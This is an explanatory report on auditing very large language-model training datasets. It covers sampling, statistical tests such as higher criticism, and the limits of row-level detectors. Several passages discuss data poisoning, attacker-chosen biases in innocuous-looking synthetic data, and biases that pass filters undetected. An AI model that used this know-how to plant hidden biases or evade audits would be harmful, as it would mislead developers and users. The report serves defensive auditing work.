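# Context limits and sampling strategies for auditing very large training datasets

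## What a training-data audit is and how much an auditor can read

A dataset audit examines training data for faults or biases that would affect a model trained on it. Here, the data is text used to train language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to continue text from an enormous general collection, including web pages, books, scientific articles and code. In post-training, it learns from a much smaller set of examples how to behave, for instance how to answer a question or when to refuse a request. A model can learn things from its data that nobody meant to include, so developers have a reason to examine the data before training.

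Auditors count data in rows, each of which is one training example, such as a document or a prompt with its response. They measure length in tokens, the short pieces of text (often a whole word, sometimes part of one) that a model works with. In a note on an early long-context model, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) put a million tokens at 700,000 words, or around seven novels. A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a window of a million tokens holds about 2,500 pages.

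### Who audits, and for what

The people who build a dataset are usually the first to check it. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 family of models, describes a program that searched all the pretraining data for any thirteen consecutive units of text that also appeared in the benchmarks the developers use to evaluate their models. A model's benchmark scores mean little if it has already seen the questions. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), from the chip maker NVIDIA, reports that the company checked the formatting of the question-and-answer data it generated for pretraining, removed duplicates and filtered the data by task.

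Many developers, however, train on data that they did not make. NVIDIA publishes much of its training data, and about 70% of the pretraining corpus that *Motif 3* (2026) describes comes from NVIDIA's collection. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) says that an outside firm, DatologyAI, curated all the model's pretraining data and generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text (text that a model wrote or rephrased). A fault in a shared collection can therefore reach models whose developers did not help make the collection. The problem is worse for companies that let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on a small dataset of their own), because a customer may have bad intentions.

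Auditors most often look for quality problems, such as duplicates, junk and leaked exam questions. They also look for social bias and for data that somebody planted on purpose, and these two concerns can overlap. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on innocuous-looking synthetic text, including stories and code, can give a model a social bias chosen by an attacker while its scores on standard capability tests hold up. The experiments cover only a small set of biases and tasks, but they show that auditors can't assume data is safe because it looks harmless. Auditors may also search for unwanted traits that came from another model. NVIDIA, for example, had a Qwen model write out the reasoning for multiple-choice questions about moral situations, and then trained its own model on the result. Any leanings the Qwen model has could pass to NVIDIA's model through that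 text. In a phenomenon called subliminal learning, such leanings pass from one model to another even when the text has no visible connection with them.

The auditor may be a person, a statistical program or an AI auditor (a language model, with or without tools, asked to examine a dataset). *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an AI auditor that examines fine-tuning jobs. The agent can request rows of the dataset one at a time, and it can get a summary of the whole dataset, which other model instances compile chunk by chunk. It can also ask the model the same question before and after fine-tuning and compare the answers. When it has enough evidence, it assigns the job a risk level.

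That last tool examines the trained model, so it goes beyond a dataset audit in the strict sense. Some auditors examine only the model. The one in *Distill to Detect* (2026) never sees the training data. It is instructed to ask the model very short questions such as "Pick one.", wipe the conversation after each, and check 15 to 20 answers for anything that appears more often than chance would explain. Questioning a model tests the behaviour that people care about, but it can only be done after training and does not by itself identify the rows responsible.

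### The sizes of datasets and of windows

Pretraining corpora now run to tens of trillions of tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion for the larger of its two models and 32 trillion for the smaller. NVIDIA used 20 trillion for Nemotron 3 Ultra and, according to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a corpus of 25 trillion for Nemotron 3 Super. Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion, Motif 3 on 12.5 trillion, and Metis-1.6 on only 805 billion. These figures can count a text twice if the model trains on it twice, so the amount of distinct text may be somewhat smaller, but it is still far more than anyone could read. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 770,000 years to read 33 trillion tokens.

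Post-training sets are hundreds of times smaller. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives figures for two openly documented model families. SmolLM3 has 37.5 billion distinct tokens of post-training data, compared with 11.2 trillion tokens in the earlier stages, and Olmo 3 has 45 billion tokens of post-training data. Research projects often use far less. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the post-training mix consists of 200,000 conversations packed into 31,402 sequences of 8,192 tokens, which is about 257 million tokens in total, or nearly 1,290 per conversation.

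By comparison, a context window can hold about a million tokens. OpenAI's model page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input because the model needs the rest for its answer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 1 million for a model released in September 2026. A few newer companies report larger windows. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) announces a window of 4 million tokens, and Mirendil (2026), a startup that builds tools for AI research, reports that its model Fern holds up to 10 million. *Mirendil 推出首款大模型 Fern 0.1，支持千万级上下文专注智能体开发* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the launch, lists screening pretraining data for duplicates, contamination and worthless content among Fern's intended uses.

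In *0G Labs unveils 0GM-2.0 AI model with 120 times the memory*, Riley (2026) reports a still larger figure of 120 million tokens. The model draws on these tokens by fetching the pieces that seem relevant from a built-in memory, which is more like searching a catalogue than having a larger context window. An auditor who does not yet know what is wrong with a dataset has no obvious thing to search for.

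The table sets the windows against the datasets.

| Dataset | Tokens | Share in a 1-million-token window | Share in a 10-million-token window | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, pretraining | 33 trillion | 1 part in 33 million | 1 part in 3.3 million | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, pretraining | 20 trillion | 1 part in 20 million | 1 part in 2 million | *Nemotron 3 Ultra* |
| Motif 3, pretraining | 12.5 trillion | 1 part in 12.5 million | 1 part in 1.25 million | *Motif 3* |
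| Metis-1.6, pretraining | 805 billion | 1 part in 805,000 | 1 part in 80,500 | *Think Twice* |
| Olmo 3, post-training | 45 billion | 1 part in 45,000 | 1 part in 4,500 | *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* |
| 200,000 conversations, post-training | 257 million | 1 part in 257 | 1 part in 26 | *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* |

Even a tenfold larger context window would leave out nearly all of a pretraining corpus, though it would leave out a smaller share of the small conversation set. The window limits how much a model can take in at once, but an auditor can still feed a dataset through it piece by piece. The obstacle is money. At Anthropic's price of $10 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.1, one pass over the conversation set costs about $2,600, a pass over Olmo 3's post-training data costs $450,000, and a pass over DeepSeek's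 pretraining corpus costs $330 million. An AI auditor can therefore read a modest post-training set from end to end, but it cannot fit the whole set in its context at once, so somebody has to decide what it should carry over from each piece to the next.

### A dataset with three planted faults

To compare the methods, this report uses an invented dataset of 1,000,000 rows, each a prompt with its response, about 300 tokens long. The total is 300 million tokens, roughly the size of the real conversation set above, though with more and shorter rows. A person reading 250 words a minute would need seven working years to finish it. A context window of 1 million tokens holds about 3,300 rows, or 0.33% of the dataset, so reading all of it would take 300 windows. A window of 10 million tokens holds about 33,000 rows, or 3.3%.

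Three faults lie in it.

- Fault A consists of 250 rows in which the response gives plainly harmful instructions, say for making a poison. They are 0.025% of the dataset.
- Fault B consists of 10,000 rows, or 1%, in which the response openly insults the user.
- Fault C lies in the 100,000 rows that compare two rival products. The response prefers one of the two in 52% of these rows, where an unbiased dataset would have 50%.

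Anyone who saw a row with Fault A or B would object to it. Fault C shows only in the totals, where the favoured product wins 52,000 comparisons and its rival 48,000. Changing 2,000 verdicts would restore the balance, but no particular 2,000 rows are wrong. Each response is a reasonable, politely argued opinion of a kind also found in clean datasets. The lean is deliberately slight. It represents any bias that a manufacturer, a political campaign or a careless data supplier might leave in a large body of text.

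Fault C also depends on a standard of comparison, unlike the insults. If one product really were a little better, 52% might be accurate, so an auditor can call it a bias only by comparing it with what normal data would show. That standard usually comes from a reference dataset, which is data that the auditor takes as normal and compares with the data under audit. It might be an earlier release of the same collection, or similar rows from a supplier the auditor trusts. In the running example, the reference figure is stipulated to be 50%. Real auditors have to find one, and if the reference dataset has the same bias, the comparison won't reveal it.

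### Failing to read and failing to recognize

An auditor who reports nothing wrong with this dataset may have missed a fault, either because the sample didn't include the rows that show it or because the auditor read those rows and didn't recognize the fault.

Fault A is likely to lead to a failure to read. It affects 250 rows in a million, so a window full of randomly chosen rows contains fewer than one of them on average, and an auditor who gets none will truthfully report that everything looked fine. Fault C is likely to lead to a failure to recognize. The same window contains more than 300 product comparisons, but all of them are unobjectionable. Even an auditor who read all 100,000 comparisons and checked each one individually would correctly conclude that nothing was wrong with any of them. Fault B avoids both problems, because a single window contains about 33 insulting replies and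 each is easy to recognize.

Faults A and C need different remedies. More reading, whether through larger samples, wider windows or a bigger budget, helps against fault A but does little against fault C as long as the auditor keeps judging rows singly. Counting which product wins exposes fault C, and the count is easy once somebody has thought of it. But nobody counts product preferences without a reason to suspect them, and a million rows of text contain too many features to count them all.

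Real audits also differ in how much they read and what they can recognize. The program in *Think Twice* read all of an 805-billion-token corpus, but it could detect only a shared run of thirteen units. It could therefore miss a reworded exam question, and it would miss faults A, B and C. When the auditing agent for fine-tuning jobs calls up single rows, its language model can recognize many kinds of fault, but at one row per request it will see few of the rows. The designers added the chunk-by-chunk summary so that the audit would miss no line. Some model then reads every row, but the summary may not mention what was wrong with it.

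Four methods recur in work on datasets too large to read at once. With random sampling, the auditor reads only a randomly chosen set of rows. With recursive summarization, a language model summarizes the dataset chunk by chunk and then summarizes the summaries. Embedding statistics compare the embeddings of the audited dataset with those of a reference dataset. Embeddings are lists of numbers that a model uses to represent texts, and similar texts get similar lists. A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to tell one kind of row from another, then scores every row in the dataset.

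## Concentrated faults and diffuse biases

A concentrated fault differs from a diffuse bias in how much evidence each row gives and how many rows give it. Statisticians measure this evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of drawing a certain row from a dataset with the fault divided by the probability of drawing it from a clean one. A row with a ratio of 1 gives no evidence either way. If the rows are independent, the auditor can multiply their ratios to get the ratio for all of them together.

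In a concentrated fault, each faulty row has a very large ratio, so one row is enough to reveal the fault. Fault A, for example, consists of 250 rows with plainly harmful instructions. If clean data contained one such row in ten million, a draw from the faulty dataset would be 2,500 times as likely to produce one. In a diffuse bias, every row has a ratio close to 1, and the bias is detectable only because many rows lean the same way. In fault C, a comparison that the favoured product wins has a ratio of 0.52/0.50, or 1.04, and one that it loses has a ratio of 0.96. Either result alone is very weak evidence, but multiplying the ratios over all 100,000 comparisons favours the bias by more than 10³⁴ to one.

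Diffuse does not mean rare. Fault A is rare and concentrated, while fault C runs through a tenth of the dataset.

"Diffuse" also doesn't mean "subtle". If the insults in fault B were sarcastic instead of open, many readers would miss them, but a more careful reader could still find each one from its row alone. Even an expert couldn't find fault C from a single row.

Label noise differs from fault C, which skews the totals without making any individual row wrong. If an annotator had reversed 5% of the product verdicts at random, those rows would be wrong, and anyone could correct them by comparing each verdict with the review's text. These errors would roughly cancel in the totals.

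### Why a lean needs a reference dataset

Auditors can often find a concentrated fault by looking for rows that differ from the rest of the dataset. This fails when every row has the same bias, because no row stands out. Jürß and Liò (2026) studied such datasets in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*. A language model with a hidden bias in favor of one subject, such as the UK or Catholicism, wrote every response, and a filter then removed explicit mentions of that subject. Models trained on this data still acquire the bias. Earlier researchers had found no reliable way to detect it in the data, even when they knew which subject to look for.

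Jürß and Liò computed an embedding of each response, subtracted the average embedding of clean responses to the same prompt, and averaged the differences over the whole dataset. They then took the 20 terms closest to that average and checked whether any related to the bias. When an unbiased copy of the same model had written the clean responses, a related term appeared for 97% of the true biases and 7% of the wrong ones. When other models had written them, the figures were 57% and 11%. Models differ in the words they tend to use, and only clean responses from a copy of the same model cancel out this difference.

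A good reference dataset therefore differs from the audited one in the suspected bias and in as little else as possible. This is hard to arrange, and no universal standard exists to use instead. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?*, an essay on telling human from AI writing, that no single distribution describes normal human prose. A schoolchild in an exam, a novelist on a fifteenth draft and a scientist working in a second language write differently, and so do different AI models.

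### What row-level detectors cannot do

A row-level detector judges each row by itself. Most content filters work this way, and so does a reviewer who marks rows "pass" or "fail" one at a time. The argument that such detectors can't catch a diffuse bias is short:

1. Each row of the biased dataset is as probable in clean data, or nearly so.
2. A row-level detector has only that row to go on, so its verdict is the same whichever dataset the row came from.
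3. Whatever it flags in the biased dataset, it will therefore flag about as often in clean data. It must either pass the rows and miss the bias, or flag clean data too.

Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that checks on individual examples are fundamentally limited when companies let customers fine-tune their models. Data can be harmful in combination even when every example in it is benign.

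The "nearly so" in the first premise can be stated exactly using the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources assign to any one set of texts. A detector's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most this distance. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) gives this bound for human and machine text, but it holds for any two sources.

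For the product comparisons in fault C, the distance is 0.02, assuming that the clean and biased comparisons differ only in how often each product wins. The best detector flags every comparison that the favoured product wins, which means 52% of the biased comparisons and 50% of the clean ones. Schnell gives a formula for this detector's error rate, which is ½(1 − 0.02), or 49%, when a comparison is equally likely to come from either dataset. A more capable model would do no better, because a single row doesn't contain enough information to identify its source more reliably.

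Total variation distance alone does not distinguish concentrated faults from diffuse ones. Over the whole dataset, the distance from clean data is about 0.00025 for fault A and 0.002 for fault C, so fault A is the smaller disturbance by this measure. But fault A's distance comes entirely from 250 decisive rows, while fault C's comes from 100,000 rows, none of which is decisive.

The argument's first premise is an assumption about the data and can be false, since a supplier who pushes a product may reuse a stock phrase that a filter can search for. A longer row can also carry more evidence, so a document with a hundred product comparisons would reveal more than a document with one. Most importantly, the argument applies only to judging each row separately, and an auditor can read rows one at a time without doing that. For example, a model can record which product won each comparison and a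 program can add up the results to test the dataset as a whole. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that enough samples make detection possible whenever the distance δ is above zero, with the number needed growing as 1/δ². Trained classifiers can use this to separate two datasets well even when they hardly beat chance on single rows. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) notes that the proof assumes both distributions are known. An auditor has to estimate the clean one from a reference dataset.

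Row-level detectors are the right tool for concentrated faults, but when a fault is rare, most of the rows they flag can be false positives. Schnell gives the example of a detector that catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 1% of the essays are AI-written, only about 16% of the flagged essays are. Fault B has the same prevalence, so a detector with the same error rates would flag 59,000 rows, of which 9,500 contain insults. For fault A it would flag about 50,000 rows, of which fewer than 240 would be harmful. A closer look at the flagged rows can separate the real faults from the false positives, because the evidence is in the rows themselves.

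### Signals that are rare and weak

Some rows are only slightly suspicious. Suppose a detector gives every row a suspicion score, scaled so that clean rows average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and faulty rows tend to score somewhat higher. Among a million rows, many clean ones will score as high as the faulty ones by chance. Statisticians call signals like this rare and weak.

The standard model comes from Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*. It sets two hypotheses about n independent scores against each other:

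- In clean data, every score comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
- In faulty data, a fraction ε of the scores comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 1, and the rest are as in clean data.

To see how rarity trades off against strength, Donoho and Jin write ε as n^(−β) and μ as √(2r ln n). A larger β means fewer faulty rows, and a larger r means a stronger signal in each. With a million rows, β = 0.5 gives 1,000 faulty rows and β = 0.75 gives about 32. Whether anyone can tell the two hypotheses apart depends on whether r exceeds a threshold, the detection boundary:

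- β − ½, for β between ½ and ¾;
- (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between ¾ and 1.

Above the boundary, some test has false alarm and miss rates that both approach zero as n grows, while below it no test does better in the limit than ignoring the data. Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, extend the result beyond normally distributed scores by deriving an explicit boundary for a much wider class.

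When β is below ½, there are enough faulty rows to shift the total noticeably, so summing the scores is enough to detect the fault. Fault C is an extreme case. If a win for the favoured product counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the mean score per comparison is only 0.04, but the total over 100,000 comparisons is more than 12 standard deviations from zero. When β is above ½, there are too few faulty rows to detect with any such sum.

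For this harder range Donoho and Jin developed a test called higher criticism, from a story that the statistician John Tukey told in a class at Princeton in 1976. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 of them are significant at the 5% level, until a senior researcher remarks that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed to test whether the number of significant results is itself surprisingly high. Donoho and Jin do this at every significance level α up to some limit, such as ½, and keep the largest value of

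√n × (share of tests significant at α − α) / √(α(1 − α)).

In an audit, each row's score provides one test. The auditor does not need to know how many rows are faulty or how strongly they show the fault.

In a simulation, Donoho and Jin took a million scores and raised 1,000 of them by about 2.04. The raised scores are easiest to detect above 4.07, about twice that value, because some 20,000 clean scores also lie above 2.04. Chance would put about 23 scores above 4.07, and the raised ones add about 21 more. The total of 44 exceeds the number expected by chance by more than four standard deviations. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2014) reports a hundred repetitions with almost the same settings, in which the values of the higher criticism statistic for clean and faulty data were well separated.

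A more obvious strategy is to sort the rows by suspicion and check whether the top of the list looks too extreme. In the model, this means testing the highest score. Donoho and Jin show that this works as well as higher criticism when β is above ¾, but not when faulty rows are more common. At 1,000 faulty rows in a million, the highest score is informative only if the faulty rows lie at least about 1.5 standard deviations above the clean ones. Higher criticism has no such minimum there, at least in theory. In practice, the theory can require a very large number of scores to hold. Donoho and Jin calculate that, for r = 0.05, the expected signal is still below the threshold with ten billion scores. The model also assumes that scores are independent, which is doubtful for a million rows written by one language model.

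Higher criticism can also combine tests of features instead of rows, which suits an auditor who doesn't know what to count. In *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables*, Donoho and Kipnis (2020) run one test for each category in a pair of tables and combine the results. An auditor could use this to compare word counts from the audited dataset with those from a reference dataset. *Higher Criticism for Discriminating Word-Frequency Tables and Testing Authorship* (2019) applies the idea to the Federalist Papers, twelve of which have disputed authorship. Relatively few words out of thousands may separate Hamilton's style from Madison's, and no single word is decisive. But word counts would probably miss fault C, because both products' names appear in a comparison whichever one wins.

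### Proving a fault and finding its rows

Higher criticism tests the dataset as a whole. Auditors usually also want to know which rows are faulty, which requires a much stronger signal. *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference* (Jin and Ke, 2014) divides the same model into four regions. Below the detection boundary, an auditor can neither detect nor identify faulty rows. When r lies between that boundary and β, an auditor can show that faulty rows are present, but any list of suspects will be about as inaccurate as an empty list, with errors (clean rows included or faulty rows left out) on the order of the number of faulty rows. When r is above β, the auditor can identify most of the faulty rows, and when it is above (1 + √(1 − β))², all of them. The table converts these boundaries into the number of standard deviations by which faulty rows must outscore clean ones. The formulas are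 exact only as the number of rows approaches infinity, so for a million rows the figures are a rough guide.

| Faulty rows in a million | To prove that some are present | To identify most of them | To identify all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| 32 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 6.9 |

The last column is out of reach for most audits. *Fundamental Limits of Exact Support Recovery in High Dimensions* (Gao and Stoev, 2018) proves that below such a boundary, no cutoff-based method can identify exactly the right items, even if it chooses the cutoff after seeing the data.

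Suppose the auditor has to remove the faulty rows, and somebody has disguised the 250 harmful answers of fault A so well that they score only 3 standard deviations above clean rows. The auditor can prove that harmful answers are present but can't reliably tell which rows they are. A cutoff at 3 would remove half of them, along with about 1,350 clean rows. To remove 95% of them, the auditor would have to lower the cutoff to about 1.36, which would also remove some 88,000 clean rows, nearly 9% of the dataset.

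That may still be a good trade-off. Jin and Ke treat listing a clean row and missing a faulty one as equally bad, but an auditor with data to spare may mind the first error less. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way of choosing a cutoff, puts the priority on keeping clean rows off the list by limiting their expected share. Donoho and Jin observe that it then finds very little when signals are rare and weak. They also describe a related problem, choosing which measurements a classifier should use. The best selection can consist almost entirely of useless measurements, because a stricter cutoff would lose too many useful ones. Someone removing poison recipes from a dataset is in a similar position, and should probably use a loose cutoff even if it deletes many harmless rows.

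Fault C needs a different remedy. An auditor who has found the imbalance can delete 4,000 randomly chosen comparisons that the favoured product wins, which leaves 48,000 wins on each side. If the auditor knows only that the dataset differs somehow from the reference, they must either find the feature responsible or reject the whole batch. When every row is biased, as in the datasets of Jürß and Liò, removing the biased rows removes the whole dataset.

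### Collection-level verdicts in practice

The gap between detecting and identifying also appears in real text. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, November 2026) presents a method that aggregates evidence from passages to documents and from documents to whole collections. The method tests whether a model was trained on given texts, which matters for copyright and privacy. This differs from a dataset audit in the sense used here, because the evidence comes from the model's behaviour and doesn't show whether the texts are faulty. But both tasks involve combining weak evidence from each document into a verdict on the whole collection.

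The method cuts long documents into chunks. For each chunk it computes several statistics, such as how well the model predicts the words, since models tend to predict text from their training data better. It combines these into one score, using a formula fitted on documents known to be in or out of the training data. It then compares the score with those of chunks the model never trained on to get a p-value, p, the chance that an unused chunk would score at least as high. A document's score is the average of cot(πp) over its chunks. Because cot(πp) is 0 at p = 0.5 and about 318 at p = 0.001, one chunk with a very low p can outweigh many uninformative ones, whereas a plain average of the chunk scores might hide it.

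Niu and colleagues use the document scores to judge both whole collections and individual documents. For a whole collection, they compare the distribution of its scores with that of documents known to be unused, and shuffle documents between the two groups to see how large a difference chance would produce. To list the individual documents that the model trained on, they apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limiting the expected share of false accusations in the list to 10%. They tested both methods on 1,000 sampled collections per setting, each with 30, 50 or 100 documents. The table gives the results for collections in which the model had trained on half of the documents. The second column is the chance that a used document scores higher than an unused one.

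| Texts and training stage | Used document outscores unused one | Collections flagged | Used documents identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers, pretraining | 75.5% | about 75% to 100% | under 10% |
| Synthetic web-style text, fine-tuning | 84.8% | 96.7% to 100% | under a third |
| Medical questions and answers, fine-tuning | 97.0% | 100% | about 75% |

With 100 scientific papers, the collection test was almost always right, but the list included fewer than one in ten of the papers responsible. Even when the model had trained on every paper in a collection, the list included only 11% to 13% of them. Each medical record gave much stronger evidence on its own, and the gap between the test and the list nearly closed, as one would expect from the theory of rare and weak signals. The collection test also has difficulty when only a small share of the texts was in the training data. When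 that share was a tenth of the synthetic texts, the test flagged 9% to 26% of the collections, compared with the 5% it may flag by mistake.

The results also depend on the choice of comparison set. When Niu and colleagues filled the medical comparison set mostly with long answers, the rate of false accusations rose above the 10% limit in collections of 30 where one record in ten had been used in training. Because differences in topic, date or source can shift the scores even without training, they recommend recording where the comparison documents came from and checking whether the verdict holds with another plausible set.

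## Random sampling

An auditor who cannot read a whole dataset can read a random sample of rows and infer what the rest is like. The number of rows needed depends on the question. If the auditor wants to know whether the dataset contains any harmful answers, finding one is enough. The sample should therefore be large enough to give a high detection probability, which is the chance that it contains at least one faulty row. To find out whether product reviews lean towards one product, the auditor has to count verdicts across many reviews and apply a statistical test. The sample must then be large enough to give the test sufficient statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a bias of a given size when that bias is present.

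Both calculations assume that every row is equally likely to enter the sample. Reading from the top of the first file doesn't meet this condition, because many datasets come sorted. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of web text in almost 200 languages, with each language's documents sorted by a quality score, so the first file of a language may be much better or worse than the last. The auditor also has to control how the sample is drawn, because a supplier who can choose or predict the sample can keep faulty rows out of it.

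### The chance of drawing a faulty row

If a share p of the rows is faulty, a randomly drawn row is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The detection probability is the chance that this does not happen:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Fault B, the insults, affects 1% of the invented dataset. A sample of 299 rows has a 95% chance of including at least one insult, and a person could read that many in about four hours. Fault A, the harmful instructions, affects 0.025%. A context window of 3,300 rows has a 56% chance of containing at least one of them, and the auditor needs about 11,900 rows, or nearly four windows, to reach 95%. For rare faults, the required sample size is inversely proportional to the fault's frequency.

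The formula is exact only if the auditor could draw the same row twice. For a sample without repeats from N rows, K of them faulty, the hypergeometric distribution gives the exact detection probability:

1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For fault A, this lowers the requirement only from 11,982 rows to 11,910. When K is small compared with N, the exact formula is close to 1 − (1 − n/N)ᴷ, because each faulty row escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N. In this form, the result depends on the number of faulty rows and the share of the dataset that the auditor reads. To have a 95% chance of catching one of 250 faulty rows, an auditor must read about 1.2% of the dataset, whatever its size. To catch a single faulty row with the same probability, the auditor must read 95% of it.

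A small random sample can reveal common faults but miss rarer ones. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) audited 26.5 million Slovak web documents that had already passed automatic filters. In one test, a language model read the openings of 300 documents drawn uniformly from the corpus and proposed rules for identifying faulty ones. A farm of machine-generated pages made up 5.32% of the corpus, so a sample of 300 would contain about 16 of its pages, and the model proposed a rule that matched it. The model found no valid rule for a family of pornographic spam. Rules found by other means for this family each matched between 0.20% and 0.39% of documents. At those rates, a sample of 300 has a 45% to 69% chance of including at least one such page but only a 12% to 33% chance of including at least two, and a reader usually needs more than one to notice a pattern.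 Reading the sample cost about a dollar. Šuppa and colleagues estimate that running the same model over the opening of every document would cost $90,000, or $12,000 at bare token prices.

When a sample of n rows contains no faulty ones, the auditor can still put an upper limit on the fault's prevalence, p. The limit is the prevalence at which a clean sample would have been only 5% likely, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so p ≈ 3/n. By this "rule of three", the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 3/n of the rows in the dataset are faulty. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

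After a clean window of 3,300 rows, the limit is 0.09%, or about 900 rows in a million. That rules out fault B, but the dataset could still contain more than three times as many harmful answers as fault A contains. An auditor who reports "no harmful content found" should report the limit too, because up to 3% of the dataset could be faulty after a clean window of 100 rows, compared with up to 0.003% after 100,000.

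### How many rows reveal a lean

A window of 3,300 rows contains about 330 product comparisons. In unbiased data, the product that fault C favours would win 165 of them on average, with a standard deviation of 9.1. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm should report a bias only if the product wins about 180 or more, which is 1.645 standard deviations above the average. With fault C present, the product wins 171.6 on average and reaches 180 in only about 18% of samples, which is the power of the test. Even an auditor who fills the whole window and counts without error will therefore miss the bias about 82% of the time.

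The number of comparisons needed for a given power is

n = [(z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

Here p₀ is the share of wins in unbiased data and p₁ is the share in biased data. The value of z₁ sets the false alarm rate (1.645 for 5%), and z₂ sets the power (0.842 for 80%). For 50% against 52%, the formula gives about 3,860 comparisons, which an auditor would find in about 38,600 rows. Because the formula squares the difference between p₁ and p₀, a lean half as large would take about four times as many comparisons.

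Auditors usually know less than this calculation assumes. An auditor who doesn't know which of the two products to suspect must test for a lean in either direction, which raises the requirement to about 4,900 comparisons. The calculation also assumes the normal figure is known to be 50%. If the auditor has to estimate it from a sample of a reference dataset, the test needs about 7,700 comparisons from each dataset.

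A more serious difficulty is that the auditor does not know to count wins for these two products. Suppose the auditor lists 10,000 possible biases, each of which a tenth of the rows can reveal, and tests for them all. At a 5% false alarm rate, a clean dataset would produce about 500 false alarms. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests. Each test then has a false alarm rate of 0.0005%, z₁ rises to 4.42, and 80% power requires about 17,300 comparisons. An auditor who stopped at 3,860 would have less than a 3% chance of finding fault C.

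The table gives the requirements for all three faults and the cost of using an AI auditor at $10 per million input tokens, the price of Claude Fable 5.1.

| What the auditor wants | Rows to read | Windows of 1 million tokens | Cost of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of drawing a row with fault B | 299 | 0.1 | $0.90 |
| 95% chance of drawing a row with fault A | 11,900 | 3.6 | $36 |
| 80% power for fault C, suspected in advance | 38,600 | 12 | $116 |
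| 80% power for fault C among 10,000 candidates | 173,000 | 52 | $519 |

Testing 10,000 candidates instead of one multiplies the sample size by only 4.5, and even the largest sample costs a few hundred dollars. Drawing up the list of candidates and getting a reader to record every item on it correctly are harder.

Some biases also appear in too few rows to be distinguished from chance, even if the auditor reads every row. If only 1% of the rows compared the two products, the whole dataset would hold 10,000 comparisons, and the favoured product would win 5,200 of them. If the auditor checked 10,000 independent features of that kind, chance alone would produce at least one lean as large in about a quarter of unbiased datasets.

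Auditors often think of a bias only after noticing something odd in a sample. They then need fresh rows to test for it, because a pattern that arose by chance in the original sample will still appear there. Šuppa and colleagues did this with the rules their AI agent wrote after exploring the Slovak corpus. They ran each rule on 28,720 documents the agent had never seen, and the share of documents it selected was between 0.86 and 1.06 times the share in the original data.

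### Readers make mistakes

The calculations so far assume a reader who flags every faulty row and no clean ones. A real reader's accuracy is measured by sensitivity, the share of faulty rows the reader flags, and specificity, the share of clean rows the reader passes. The false positive rate is 1 minus the specificity.

Low sensitivity raises the number of rows to read. A reader who recognizes half of the faulty rows must read about twice as many rows, so the 3 in the rule of three becomes a 6. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of language models as judges of automated transaction agents, reports a recall of about 0.2 for the judge, measured over patterns of defects. A reader who recognized only a fifth of faulty rows would have to read about 60,000 rows for a 95% chance of finding fault A.

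A low specificity produces false alarms. A reader with a 1% false positive rate flags about 33 clean rows in a window of 3,300, while fault A contributes less than one row on average. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the general formula for the share of flagged cases that are real:

sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

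For a reader with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, this share is 49% for fault B and 2.3% for fault A. Rereading the 33 or so flagged rows removes the false alarms but doesn't recover any faulty rows that the first reader missed.

Rereading is less practical when the auditor wants to know how common a fault is and the reader has flagged thousands of rows. For this purpose, epidemiologists have a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it by splitting the flagged share into correct flags and false alarms:

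flagged share = sensitivity × true prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true prevalence).

Solving for the true prevalence gives

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

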